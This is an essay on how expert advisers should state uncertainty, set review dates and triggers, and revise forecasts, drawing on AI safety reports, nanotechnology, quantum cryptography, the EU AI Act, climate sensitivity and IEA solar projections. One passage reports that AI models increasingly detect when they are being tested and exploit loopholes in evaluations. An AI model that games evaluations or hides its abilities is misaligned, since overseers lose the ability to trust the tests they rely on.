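AI advisers have tended to state many doubts and make few forecasts, unlike the IPCC, which in 2007 published a number and put its doubts in the text. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2024), the first international report on AI safety, says that "in many cases the report does not put forward confident views" because scientists had yet to reach a consensus on the risks. Seventy-five experts contributed to it in about six months.

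On the pace of progress, the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI said that some experts thought a slowdown "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress "possible or likely". A minister can see from this that a plan built on one forecast would be unsafe. The report also gave officials something to watch by identifying the question behind the disagreement, which is whether more computing power and better versions of existing techniques will be enough or whether AI needs new breakthroughs. It reported agreement where it found it, including a broad consensus that the AI systems of the day lacked the abilities needed to escape human control.

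The minister can't tell from this sentence how deep the disagreement was. It omits how many experts held each view, what they meant by a slowdown and by what date they expected it. "Possible or likely" groups experts who would say 5% with experts who would say 80%. The two camps may even overlap, since an expert who gives a slowdown an 85% chance and extremely rapid progress a 5% chance fits both descriptions.

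The writers had reasons for holding back. Much of the research was new, some of it had not been peer reviewed, and a vote among 75 people chosen for other purposes would have been a poor measure of expert opinion. But they could have asked each contributor for a probability and published the spread with a warning about these limits. The 2026 edition partly did this by quoting numbers from outside forecasters.

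The interim report also has an annex, "Differing views", where members of the Expert Advisory Panel could record any remaining disagreement. It contains two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland. In one he objected that the tone was "excessively negative" and might weaken the report's effect on policymakers. In the other he asked for more on AI's social effects and on human rights assessments. The annex has nothing on the pace of progress, the subject on which the experts differed most. Brysse and colleagues believe climate scientists lean towards less alarming conclusions, but nobody has shown that AI advisers do the same, and the only complaint about tone in the annex was that the report was too negative.

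### Showing a split to the reader

When advisers disagree about a question, they can give a separate range for each possible answer. In 2007 the IPCC could have published one range for the processes it could calculate and another that included rapid ice loss. On AI, a panel could give one forecast that holds if existing techniques are enough and another that holds if they are not. This works when the dispute depends on a single question. The advisers should also say how likely each answer is, if they can.

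A named minority view works well when experts disagree about reasons rather than numbers. It should include the dissenters' evidence, the majority's answer and the number of experts on each side. Without that count, two dissenters can look like half the field, which helps anyone who wants to delay a decision. A company or government that dislikes the majority's finding also has a motive to get a sympathetic expert onto the committee.

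Advisers can also publish every panel member's estimate without averaging them. The US Federal Reserve does this with its officials' interest rate forecasts, which appear as anonymous dots on a chart. Suppose ten experts put the chance of some dangerous AI ability by 2030 at 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 70, 70, 75, 75 and 75%. The average is 40%, or "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's scale, a view none of the ten holds. A minister who sees the separate estimates can tell that there are two camps and ask why they differ. Anonymity helps members be frank, but it prevents readers from checking who has a commercial interest in the answer.

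Oppenheimer and colleagues suggested short, focused reports from smaller groups, perhaps even from competing teams, for cases where experts disagree about how bad things could get. Competing teams don't need each other's consent, so they have less reason to drop a finding that only one of them believes. Governments would then have to judge between the reports, and they may be no better at that than a committee of experts.

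A single body can do something similar with a separate statement of tail outcomes, meaning outcomes that are improbable but serious enough to matter for policy. For each outcome, it would describe the event, the date, the conditions under which it could happen, the evidence for it and why the experts can't give a reliable probability. If the experts can agree that the chance is above 1% or below 10%, the statement should include that. It should also explain which decisions it is for, because a town that raised its promenade by 2 m because of the IPCC's dashed line would probably waste its money. The statement should appear in the same table as the main range, since that is the part people copy.

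## Setting review dates and triggers

An advisory body that publishes a range and a statement of tail outcomes also has to decide when to revisit them. It can set a review date, a revision trigger, or both. A trigger can be a named event, such as an independent laboratory confirming a result, or a measured quantity crossing a threshold, such as a factory making more than a tonne of a substance in a year. People have to be responsible for watching for the date or trigger and acting on it.

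| | Calendar date | Named event | Measured quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must watch** | Anyone with a diary | People close enough to the research to recognise the event | Whoever takes the measurement, often the developer |
| **Who must act** | The body that promised the review | Officials who accept that the event has happened | Officials with the power to respond to the number |
| **How it fails** | Evidence arrives between dates, or the date passes without a decision | The danger comes from an event that nobody listed, or people dispute whether the event has happened | The quantity stops tracking the danger |

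An advisory body can set both a review date and triggers for an earlier review. It can then respond to sudden changes before the scheduled date and still use the scheduled review to catch slow changes that the triggers don't cover.

### Nanotechnology in Britain

In July 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published a report the British government had commissioned on nanotechnologies, which work with structures up to about 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. Some of the public worry at the time was about "grey goo", the engineer Eric Drexler's idea that tiny machines could copy themselves until they had consumed everything around them.

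The academies found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and directed regulators to more pressing concerns. They also had little evidence on whether manufactured nanoparticles harm people or wildlife, but they asked for research on the particles and for precautions, such as keeping loose particles out of the environment as far as possible until scientists knew more. It was reasonable to treat the two risks differently, because factories were already making nanoparticles, while nobody had a working design for a self-replicating machine. But the academies gave no probability for either danger and did not say what observations would change their minds.

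The academies relied on fixed dates instead, and asked for independent reviews after two and five years. The government agreed but counted from its own response in February 2005, so it promised the reviews for 2007 and 2010 in a ministerial statement (UK Parliament, 2005). It gave the work to its own advisory body, the Council for Science and Technology, co-chaired by David King, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. The academies nominated two of the review group's outside members.

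The Council for Science and Technology's *Nanosciences and Nanotechnologies* (2007) came out on schedule, and its strongest findings were about funding. The government had promised "an immediate programme of research" into the hazards, but in five years it had spent only about £3 million on toxicology and on health and environmental effects, while a single research council was spending £40 million a year on developing nanotechnologies. The government had left safety research to compete for ordinary grants, which basic toxicology seldom wins because it is rarely novel. Like the academies, the Council for Science and Technology wanted £5–6 million a year for safety research for ten years.

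The review also let the original advisers, the two academies, comment again. In the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2006), they told the council that Britain had lost its early lead in responsible development because of slow progress. They were pleased that the council endorsed many of their concerns, according to the Royal Society's *Initial response to CST's review of Government's progress on nanotechnologies* (2007).

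The council also concluded that nothing had happened since February 2005 to raise new issues, so the 2004 report remained "fully valid". That conclusion deserves less weight than the other. Twelve organisations had answered the call for evidence, and the council also held seminars and interviews, but Britain had funded very little of the research that might have revealed a new hazard, so a review could easily find that nothing had changed.

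The medicines regulator had the same problem when it tied its review to an event. In 2006 it decided that its existing rules would be enough until research identified toxic risks unique to nanomaterials. This was a reasonable trigger, but the regulator relied on others to do the research, which the government was barely funding. The regulator had also left the national committee on nanotechnology standards, which the Council for Science and Technology found deeply concerning.

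In May 2008, between the two dates, a group of scientists reported that long, straight carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like damage when injected into the abdomens of mice. One of them, Ken Donaldson, had sat on the council's review group. The small pilot experiment did not show that workers would inhale enough nanotubes to fall ill, but a result like this should prompt advisers to look again. Under the promised timetable, the next review was up to two years away.

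### A definition due for review in 2014

The EU set a review date for a definition rather than a forecast. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 18 October 2011 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2011) defines a nanomaterial as a material in which at least half the particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. EU laws on chemicals, biocides and medical devices adopted this test to determine which products need extra safety information.

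The Commission had little scientific basis for choosing 50%. Its scientific advisers had suggested a statistical method that gave a threshold of 0.15%, which the Commission rejected because it would have covered too many common materials. It promised to review the definition by December 2014, in particular whether 50% was too high or too low.

The European Commission's *Review of the Commission Recommendation 2011/696/EU on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) describes what followed:

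- In 2013 and 2014 officials surveyed users of the definition and held a workshop.
- In 2014 and 2015 the Commission's research centre published three reports, the last of which set out options for changing the wording.
- In 2017 the Commission published a roadmap that called for one more consultation.
- In 2021 it held that consultation and received 137 responses, 74 of them from industry.
- In June 2022 it adopted a new definition, seven and a half years after the review date.

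The Commission had therefore started on time and had its main options by 2015. It had set a date for a review but not for a decision, and nothing happened if the date passed.

The delay also held up officials responsible for food and cosmetics, who had been working out how to bring their older definitions into line with the 2011 text. When the review began, they decided to wait for the result. A promised review can leave a rule less settled than a rule with no review date, because people put off acting on wording that may soon change.

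The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 10 June 2022 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) kept the 50% threshold from the 2011 definition. The 2011 version had let lawmakers choose a lower figure, down to 1%, where health or environmental concerns justified it. No EU law had used this option, and the Commission removed it over the objections of campaign groups. Most of the other changes clarified terms. The recommendation also calls for the Commission's research centre to keep guidance on measurement up to date.

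The delay gave the Commission much more evidence than it would have had in December 2014. Laboratories improved their methods for measuring particles, and by 2021 the Commission could draw on experience with chemicals law, which had not required companies to use the definition until 2020. The Commission could still have announced in 2015 that the 50% threshold would stay for the time being, which would have given the food and cosmetics officials an answer.

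The review recommended leaving the new definition alone for at least five years, to give lawmakers time to adopt it. It had missed its own deadline by a long way, and it proposed no date for the next review, saying only that the Commission should look at the definition again "at some point in time".

A stricter arrangement is a sunset clause, under which a rule lapses on a set date unless somebody renews it. This forces a decision, but it would be dangerous for a definition on which several laws depend. An advisory body can much more safely do the equivalent with a forecast, by printing an expiry date on it and stating that officials should not cite it after that date.

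### Counting tonnes and qubits

A threshold on a measured quantity can trigger action without a set date, provided that the quantity tracks the danger. REACH, the EU's chemicals law, requires companies to register a substance once they make or import more than one tonne of it a year. Weight is a fair guide to how much of an ordinary chemical people might encounter, but it is a poor guide for nanomaterials, because a single particle one millimetre wide weighs as much as a trillion particles 100 nanometres wide. The British government had accepted by 2005 that one tonne might not be the right trigger for nanomaterials, but the Council for Science and Technology was still asking it to deal with the gap two years later.

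Advisers on quantum computing had a harder problem because they needed to track a quantity that would give them years of warning. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can represent combinations of 0 and 1. A large enough machine could work out the secret keys behind RSA and similar encryption, which protects much of the internet's traffic. Physical qubits often have errors, so engineers plan to combine many physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit.

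In 2019, a US National Academies committee said it would be "highly unexpected" for a quantum computer able to break RSA-2048 to be built within ten years, and that it was too early to predict when a large, error-corrected machine would exist. It proposed tracking progress first by how fast the number of physical qubits grew at a constant error rate, and later by the number of logical qubits. It also asked researchers to report their results in a common way so that outsiders could compare machines.

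A government could have based a revision trigger on these measures. The committee estimated that breaking even a 1,024-bit RSA key, which is weaker than RSA-2048, would take a machine more than 100,000 times as large as those of the time, with error rates about 100 times lower. Growing by a factor of 100,000 in ten years would take nearly 17 doublings, or about one every seven months. The government could have decided, for example, to reopen the forecast if the number of qubits doubled faster than once a year for two years running.

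But the number of qubits needed can change as well as the number available. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million physical qubits could break RSA-2048 in eight hours. In 2025 Gidney cut the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week, without assuming better hardware. A review trigger set at 20 million qubits would therefore have become outdated. Tracking the ratio of qubits needed for an attack to qubits available is safer, with a cryptographer updating the number needed whenever someone publishes a better method.

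### Mosca's inequality

The committee also urged governments and companies to start moving to new encryption straight away, even though it thought a code-breaking machine was probably more than ten years off. Its reason was that the damage could be severe and the change would be slow. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, had already expressed this reasoning as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *y* the number of years an organisation needs to replace its encryption, and *z* the number of years until somebody can break the old encryption. The organisation is already late if

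*x* + *y* > *z*.

This holds because an adversary can copy encrypted messages now and store them until it can read them. The last message under the old encryption is sent in year *y* and must stay secret until year *x* + *y*. If the old encryption fails before then, the adversary can read the message while it must still be secret. The table uses invented figures and assumes that an organisation needs eight years to change its encryption and that the old encryption fails in 15 years.

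| Data | Years it must stay secret (*x*) | *x* + *y* | Result if *z* = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 1 | 9 | Safe, with six years to spare |
| Tax records | 10 | 18 | Messages sent in the last three years before the change are exposed |
| Names of informants | 40 | 48 | All messages sent before the change are exposed, including those from the past 25 years |

Under the inequality, the tax office needs its old encryption to survive for 18 years. The ten-year forecast could not settle the question for the office because the committee had made no forecast beyond ten years. If "highly unexpected" meant a 5% chance within ten years and the yearly chance stayed constant, the total chance over 18 years would be about 9%, or more if progress sped up. A tax office might accept that risk, but an intelligence agency could not, because some of its messages would be at risk even if it changed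 its encryption that day.

Advisers should choose a forecast's horizon by asking how long the decision takes to carry out and how long its effects last. The inequality depends on the accuracy of its inputs, and *z*, the time until a quantum computer can break current encryption, is a guess. Organisations also tend to underestimate *y*, the time needed to replace that encryption, because some of it is in equipment they have forgotten about. But *y* is the only one of the three that an organisation can shorten itself, which is why the committee's advice concentrated on starting early.

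### December 2026

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics. The companies do not regard them as an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the new "post-quantum" standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which use different mathematics.

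A trigger based on the number of qubits would not have prompted a review, because the discovery involved no advance in quantum hardware. Both of the committee's measures could have stayed unchanged while AI systems changed the outlook for encryption.

The 2019 forecast has not failed either. It concerned quantum computers and RSA-2048, and the Financial Times reported that the new findings do not break RSA-2048. But an official who had read "highly unexpected" as general reassurance about internet encryption would have misread it, because the committee had examined only one way current encryption might fail, and the 2026 discoveries involved a different one.

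A better trigger would describe the harm instead of a particular way of causing it. For example, an advisory body could promise to meet whenever credible evidence shows that the resources needed to break a widely used encryption system have fallen tenfold, by any method. It should apply the same test to the replacement standards. Anthropic also said that the weaknesses are unrelated to its own recent papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind most of NIST's post-quantum standards. Advisers who treat those standards as safe need to watch lattice research as closely as quantum hardware.

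Someone who can see the evidence also has to watch for such a trigger. The companies told the US government about the weaknesses first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reported that they were also restricting access to cryptographic research. Secrecy makes sense while systems remain unprotected, but it means that an advisory body working only from published literature, as the IPCC does, would have learned of the event from a press release. A body responsible for such a subject needs some members with security clearance, or an agreement that companies and agencies will tell its chair when a trigger has occurred, without giving the details.

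Starting early, as the committee had recommended, helped against a threat it had not been studying. NIST had published post-quantum standards by December 2026, so governments and companies could begin switching to them. On 2 December, eight large technology companies backed the US government's call to adopt the standards as soon as possible, according to Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own deadline from several years away to the first half of 2027. CyberScoop interpreted their statement as a strong sign that no collapse of encryption was imminent in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026). The companies still recommended moving faster.

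Mosca's inequality shows the limits of replacing encryption faster. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's encryption will fail in three years (*z*) and protects data that must stay secret for ten (*x*). If the company takes four years to replace it (*y*), *x* + *y* exceeds *z* by 11 years. If it takes six months, the excess is seven and a half years. In both cases, seven of those years have already passed, and an adversary may already have stored the messages sent during them. Faster replacement protects only messages the company has not yet sent.

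### Setting an AI threshold early enough

Officials should likewise set a threshold for AI low enough to leave them time to respond, and the faster the technology moves, the lower the threshold has to be.

Suppose a government needs 18 months to take advice and legislate, and wants new rules in place before AI systems can complete software projects that take a month, or about 160 hours. If task lengths double every seven months, they will grow about sixfold in 18 months, so the government should start when systems reach 27 hours. If they double every four months, they will grow about 23-fold, and it should start at seven hours. METR's measurement for February 2026 was 12 hours. A government planning for the faster rate would have had to start in late 2025, and one planning for the slower rate would have to start in about October 2026. If a government waited until systems reached 160 hours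 to start, its rules would arrive 18 months late.

These figures assume a success rate of about half, so a government concerned with dependable performance has somewhat longer. A low threshold carries the opposite risk of false alarms. Officials can limit the disruption by tying the low threshold to a small response, such as a meeting and a published note, and keeping new laws for a higher one.

AI companies already use such thresholds. In 2025, twelve of them published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models, according to Bengio and colleagues. Many of these frameworks contain "if-then" commitments, under which the company adds safeguards if a model reaches a specified level of dangerous ability. Most of these commitments are voluntary. The company normally chooses the threshold, runs the test and decides on the response itself, so it has a commercial reason to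 find that a model falls just below the threshold.

The tests are also becoming less dependable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability may go undetected before release. An advisory body that bases a trigger on such tests should ask for evidence that the model performed to its full ability, and combine the tests with information that is harder to disguise, such as reports of actual misuse.

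The wording of a threshold determines what happens when the evidence is uncertain. If a company promises safeguards once it has evidence that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, a poor test will keep the safeguards off. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 did so because their tests could not rule out such help. If the threshold is worded so that safeguards are required unless tests rule out such help, a poor test leads to more caution, and the company has a reason to pay for a better one.

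### What a named event would do to a forecast

An event is a useful trigger for review only if it would change an estimate enough to change a decision. Advisers can check this in advance by asking for a conditional forecast, the probability of an outcome if the event occurs.

Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study of this sort, in which superforecasters put the chance of a dramatic speed-up in AI progress at 8%. Their estimate rose to 18% when they assumed that AI outperformed people at month-long research projects.

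Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, shows how much weight the advisers gave the event. The rule is simplest with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not.

1. Before the event, the odds of a speed-up are 8/92, or about 0.087.
2. After the event, they are 18/82, or about 0.220.
3. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.220/0.087, or about 2.5.

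This last number, the likelihood ratio, means that the superforecasters thought AI was about two and a half times as likely to outdo people at month-long research in a world heading for a speed-up as in one that was not. That is moderate evidence. Moving them from 8% to even odds would have taken an event with a ratio of 11.5. If the AI forecasting experts, whose median was 20%, had assigned the event the same ratio, they would have moved to about 39%.

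The two figures also limit how likely the event can be. The 8% must equal the average of the estimates with and without the event, weighted by the chance of each. The event's chance therefore cannot exceed 8/18, or 44%, even if a speed-up is impossible without it. If its chance were 25%, the estimate without it would have to be about 4.7%, because 0.25 × 18 + 0.75 × 4.7 is about 8. In that case, if the deadline passes and AI still cannot do such research, the superforecasters should lower their estimate from 8% to about 4.7%. Advisers seldom plan for such reductions, but a trigger that can only raise estimates will bias their forecasts upwards over time.

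These calculations hold exactly for one consistent person, but the published figures are group medians, and the person at the median may change from one question to the next. The study was also a pilot, and it is better evidence that forecasters can answer such questions than that 18% is the right figure.

The event should trigger a review only if it raises the superforecasters' estimate past the probability at which a precaution becomes worth taking. It does so if that threshold is 12%, but not if it is 5%, which the estimate already exceeds, or 30%, which it still doesn't reach.

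The event also needs a clear definition and people to judge whether it has happened. "Outdoing people at month-long research" could mean winning a contest set by a company or producing results that other scientists use. The advisory body should name the projects, the human competitors and the judges before anyone knows the result. Otherwise, a government that would find it expensive to act on the result will be tempted to argue about the definition.

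### Triggers in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives this kind of arrangement legal force. Its best-known threshold concerns the computing power used to train a general-purpose model. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Commission presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and then has extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. The developer can try to show that its model is an exception.

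Computing power has a practical advantage over test scores because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. A model also can't hide it by behaving differently under test. But computing power measures only an input to training, and the ability that a given amount produces keeps changing. If the computing power needed for a given performance keeps falling about threefold a year, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations two years later using about a ninth of the computing power, well below the threshold.

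Bengio and colleagues also report that more of the improvement now comes after a model's initial training, including from letting it use more computing power for each answer. The threshold counts only the computing power used to build a model, not to run it. Two models trained with the same amount of computing power may therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

The Act allows for some of this. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and the Act names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for doing so. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change. This procedure is quicker than ordinary legislation, but the Commission has to decide for itself that a change is necessary, and the Act sets no date for that decision. The nanomaterials review shows how long the Commission can take over a threshold even when there is a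 date.

Lowering the threshold to catch efficient new models would also catch many older, weaker ones, since developers using ordinary methods need more computing power to reach the same ability. No single threshold can separate the two groups, so the Act also lets the Commission designate models below it, using criteria such as their abilities, number of users and training data.

The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. It must give its reasons and describe the facts. The panel cannot give companies orders, but unlike most advisory bodies, it has a formal right to start a regulator's process without being asked.

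Unlike a fixed numerical threshold, an alert can respond to a danger that no one foresaw, but how well it works depends on what the experts can see. They can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, but they first need enough evidence to justify the request. The early signs of a new ability may exist only inside the company, as they did with the cryptographic weaknesses.

After the panel issues an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers but does not have to. This discretion is sensible, because experts can be wrong and the Commission is responsible for the result. But the Act does not require the Commission to publish a reply. If it had to publish its decision and reasons within a month, the panel would learn whether anyone had weighed its evidence, and the Commission would keep its discretion.

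## Revising a published assessment

When a review date arrives or a trigger occurs, an advisory body has to decide how much to change its published assessment. If it changes too little, ministers keep using an old estimate with a new date on it. If it reacts to every new result, officials have to keep rewriting their plans. Climate scientists have been revising an official estimate of the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide since 1979.

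### Climate sensitivity since 1979

Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In 1979 a panel of the US National Research Council, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated it as "near 3°C with a probable error of ± 1.5°C", or 1.5 to 4.5°C. This range was wider than the 2 to 3.5°C given by the more realistic climate models of the time. In 1982 a second panel saw no need for a substantial revision. Its leader, Smagorinsky, wrote in *Effects on Climate* that the outcome was reassuring, but also disappointing because large uncertainties remained.

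| Assessment | Stated range | What the range meant |
|---|---|---|
| Charney's panel, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C | A "probable error" around 3°C |
| IPCC, 1990, 1996 and 2001 | 1.5–4.5°C | Expert judgement, based largely on climate models |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2–4.5°C | Likely (at least 66%), with a best estimate of about 3°C |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | Likely, with no best estimate |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4°C | Likely, with a best estimate of 3°C |

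The same range did not always express the same confidence. In statistics, a probable error marks a range with an even chance of containing the true value. If Charney's panel used the phrase that way, and the uncertainty followed a bell curve, its 66% range would have been about 0.9 to 5.1°C. The IPCC's "likely" range of 1.5 to 4.5°C in 2013 would then have been a much more confident statement than the panel's identical range. The IPCC had also called the range "likely" in 2001, but according to the IPCC (2007), that report used the word in a general sense, not its calibrated one.

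The 2007 assessment raised the lower end to 2°C because several largely independent kinds of evidence pointed to similar values. The 2013 assessment brought it back down and withdrew the best estimate, citing a lack of agreement between lines of evidence. Pearce (2013) wrote on a University of Nottingham blog that the lower figure seemed to be a small piece of good news, but found the missing best estimate more interesting.

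The disagreement in 2013 came from estimates based on warming measured since the nineteenth century, which were lower than the others for reasons nobody could yet quantify. Gavin (2020) explains in *Climate Sensitivity* that scientists later traced the gap mainly to the uneven warming of the oceans. Clouds and other parts of the climate system respond differently depending on where the sea surface warms. The pattern so far has held warming down, and scientists expect it to change, so the measured record alone understates future warming.

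### How separate lines of evidence narrowed the range

Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021) drew on four lines of evidence in *The Earth’s Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, the IPCC chapter behind the 2021 figures. Studies of physical processes, such as the behaviour of clouds, gave a likely range of 2.5 to 5.1°C. Measured warming since the nineteenth century pointed to a value likely above 2.2°C, and ancient climates to one likely below 4.5°C. The fourth line, emergent constraints, uses relationships across many climate models between each model's sensitivity and something scientists can observe. It gave a very likely (at least 90%) range of 1.5 to 5°C.

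None of these was as narrow as the combined likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. Combining them narrows the range because a value has to fit all the evidence at once. The table illustrates this with invented figures, starting from a 20% chance that sensitivity is low, 60% that it is in the middle and 20% that it is high. In this example, the measured warming would be a fifth as likely if sensitivity were low as if it were in the middle, and four-fifths as likely if it were high. For the evidence from ancient climates, the figures are three-tenths and a fifth.

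| Evidence used | Below 2°C | 2–4.5°C | Above 4.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Measured warming only | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| Ancient climates only | 9% | 86% | 6% |
| Both | 2% | 93% | 5% |

In this example, most of the evidence against high values comes from ancient climates, and little comes from measured warming. The last row is each starting probability multiplied by both factors, with the results rescaled to add up to 100%. Before rescaling, the results are 20 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 1.2 for low sensitivity, 60 for the middle band and 20 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 3.2 for high sensitivity.

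The multiplication is valid only if the lines of evidence are independent. If one mistaken temperature record had affected both, the calculation would count that mistake twice. Many studies of emergent constraints reuse the same climate models, so Forster and colleagues did not multiply their results together, and they widened the range they drew from them. They also noted that statistically combining the other three lines put the upper end of the very likely range close to 5°C anyway. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) had combined those three lines the year before and calculated a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C, which stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C when they changed their assumptions.

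The IPCC authors also stopped using the models' own sensitivities as direct evidence. Modelling groups share code, so their models are not independent, and the other lines of evidence already included information from the models. The newest models' sensitivities varied more than the previous generation's and were higher on average, with about a dozen above 4.5°C. Had the authors followed the older practice, they might have raised or widened the range just as the rest of the evidence was narrowing it.

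Judgement still played a part in the final figures. Forster and colleagues rounded to the nearest half degree and placed each end of the likely range about halfway between the best estimate and the corresponding end of the very likely range, which was 2 to 5°C. Evidence that lowered the upper end of the likely range from 4.0 to 3.8°C before rounding would not change the published number.

### Whether the old range was an anchor

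Some scholars suspect that the 1979 range lasted so long partly because it was already there, serving as an anchor. Psychologists use "anchor" for a starting number that people adjust too little, a habit the IPCC warns its authors about in its guidance. Sociologists use it for a fixed point that lets scientists and officials work together. Lahn's *Boundary Objects* reviews a 1998 study by van der Sluijs and colleagues that treats climate sensitivity as an anchor in the sociological sense. Modellers had used the measure to compare their models, and it then became a shorthand for how serious climate change would be. In 1995 the IPCC's chair, Bert Bolin, presented the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C to governments at the first UN climate conference in Berlin. After that, changing the range would have affected diplomacy as well as science.

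The IPCC's second assessment, in 1996, offers some support for the psychological version. The 17 models had an average sensitivity of 3.8°C and a standard deviation of 0.78°C. The lower end of the published range was almost three standard deviations below that average, while the upper end was less than one above it. A range based only on the models would have been nearer 3 to 4.6°C. But the IPCC's authors had good reason to distrust the models, which handled clouds crudely and might all have been wrong in the same direction. These figures alone are not enough to tell whether the published range reflects anchoring or sensible caution.

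The best argument against anchoring is that later scientists reached almost the same central value. Forster and colleagues put it at 3°C using evidence that Charney's panel did not have. The changes in 2007 and 2013 also suggest that authors were willing to move the range. Even so, Oppenheimer and colleagues argued reasonably that published numbers become fixed in policymakers' minds. A minister who heard "1.5 to 4.5" in 1979, 1990 and 2013 had no way to tell that the science behind it had changed.

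### A test for slow updating

Statisticians have a simple test for whether a forecaster is updating too slowly. If a forecaster uses all the available information, today's estimate equals the average of the estimates they might hold tomorrow, weighted by the chance of each. In symbols, if *p*ₜ is the estimate at time *t* and E stands for the expected value given what the forecaster knows then,

E(*p*ₜ₊₁) = *p*ₜ.

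The same rule linked the superforecasters' 8% chance of an AI speed-up to their estimates of that chance if the named event did or did not happen. If an adviser can already tell which way their next revision will go, for example because every possible result of an experiment would raise their estimate, they should revise it now.

Revisions should average zero over time, so a long run in one direction deserves suspicion, but it can occur without any error. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of an accident within ten years should lower that figure slightly after every year without one, and may do so nine times in a row. The small reductions balance the rare occasion when the accident happens and the figure jumps to 100%. A reviewer therefore has to ask whether large revisions in the other direction were a real possibility. The rule applies to averages, not to the ends of a range, which should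 move closer together as evidence accumulates.

Estimates of climate sensitivity pass this test, though there have been few revisions to examine. The official estimate was about 3°C in 1979, 2007 and 2021, while the lower end of the range rose, fell and rose again.

### The International Energy Agency and solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises its member governments on energy, fares much worse. Its annual *World Energy Outlook* projects how much electricity each technology will generate over the coming decades. The world added 50 gigawatts (GW) of solar power in 2015, but the editions from 2002 to 2010 had projected between 1 and 5 GW, according to *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), an article from Unearthed, Greenpeace's journalism unit.

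The highest of those projections for 2015 was 5 GW. That figure had to rise tenfold in the five years after 2010, or by an average of 58% a year. The expected change in an estimate that used all the available information would have been zero.

Those nine editions all forecast the same year, so one unexpected boom could have made every one too low, and they do not count as nine separate failures. The sequence of revisions is better evidence. The technology writer Ramez Naam said in pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics* that the agency found its forecasts too low every year and raised them slightly. If each of the eight revisions across the nine editions was equally likely to go up or down, the chance of all eight going up would be 1 in 256.

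According to Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the agency raised its starting point each year to match the latest sales, then projected that annual installations would stay at about that level. If a 10 GW market grew by 30% a year, successive flat projections for five years after the start would be 10, 13, 17, 22 and 29 GW, and the real figure would be 37 GW. Every revision is upward, and each is larger than the last. A forecaster who noticed this pattern in the second or third year could have projected growth instead.

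Not all the agency's solar projections were flat. Its 2011 outlook projected that solar output would grow by 15% a year, from 20 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2009 to 740 TWh in 2035, according to pv magazine's *EuPD Research* (2011). World output passed 740 TWh in about 2020, some 15 years earlier than projected.

The agency replies that these projections were never forecasts. Its central scenario at the time, New Policies, estimated what would happen if governments carried out the policies they had already announced. On this account, the projections rose because governments kept adopting stronger policies, and the agency would have been wrong to anticipate laws that nobody had proposed.

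The reply is partly right, because a projection that holds only under named policies is a conditional forecast, and critics should judge it by what happens when those policies stay in place. But policy doesn't easily explain why, year after year, the projections show the market ceasing to grow as soon as they begin. The agency also publishes renewables outlooks that it does call forecasts, and these have moved sharply too. In December 2022 it forecast 76% more growth than it had two years earlier (Gabbatiss, 2022, *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*), which is equivalent to raising the forecast by a third in each of two successive years. The agency attributed the latest rise to a wave of new policies, which is a legitimate reason to revise. A long series of large revisions made for this reason suggests that the forecaster should expect more new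 policies, though a single one proves little.

An academic review of the outlooks from 1993 to 2022, which pv magazine reported on in 2025, found that their projections were largely accurate for total energy demand but far too low for solar power. The agency's methods worked for a large system that changes slowly and failed for a small industry with rapidly falling costs, so carelessness does not seem to explain the solar errors.

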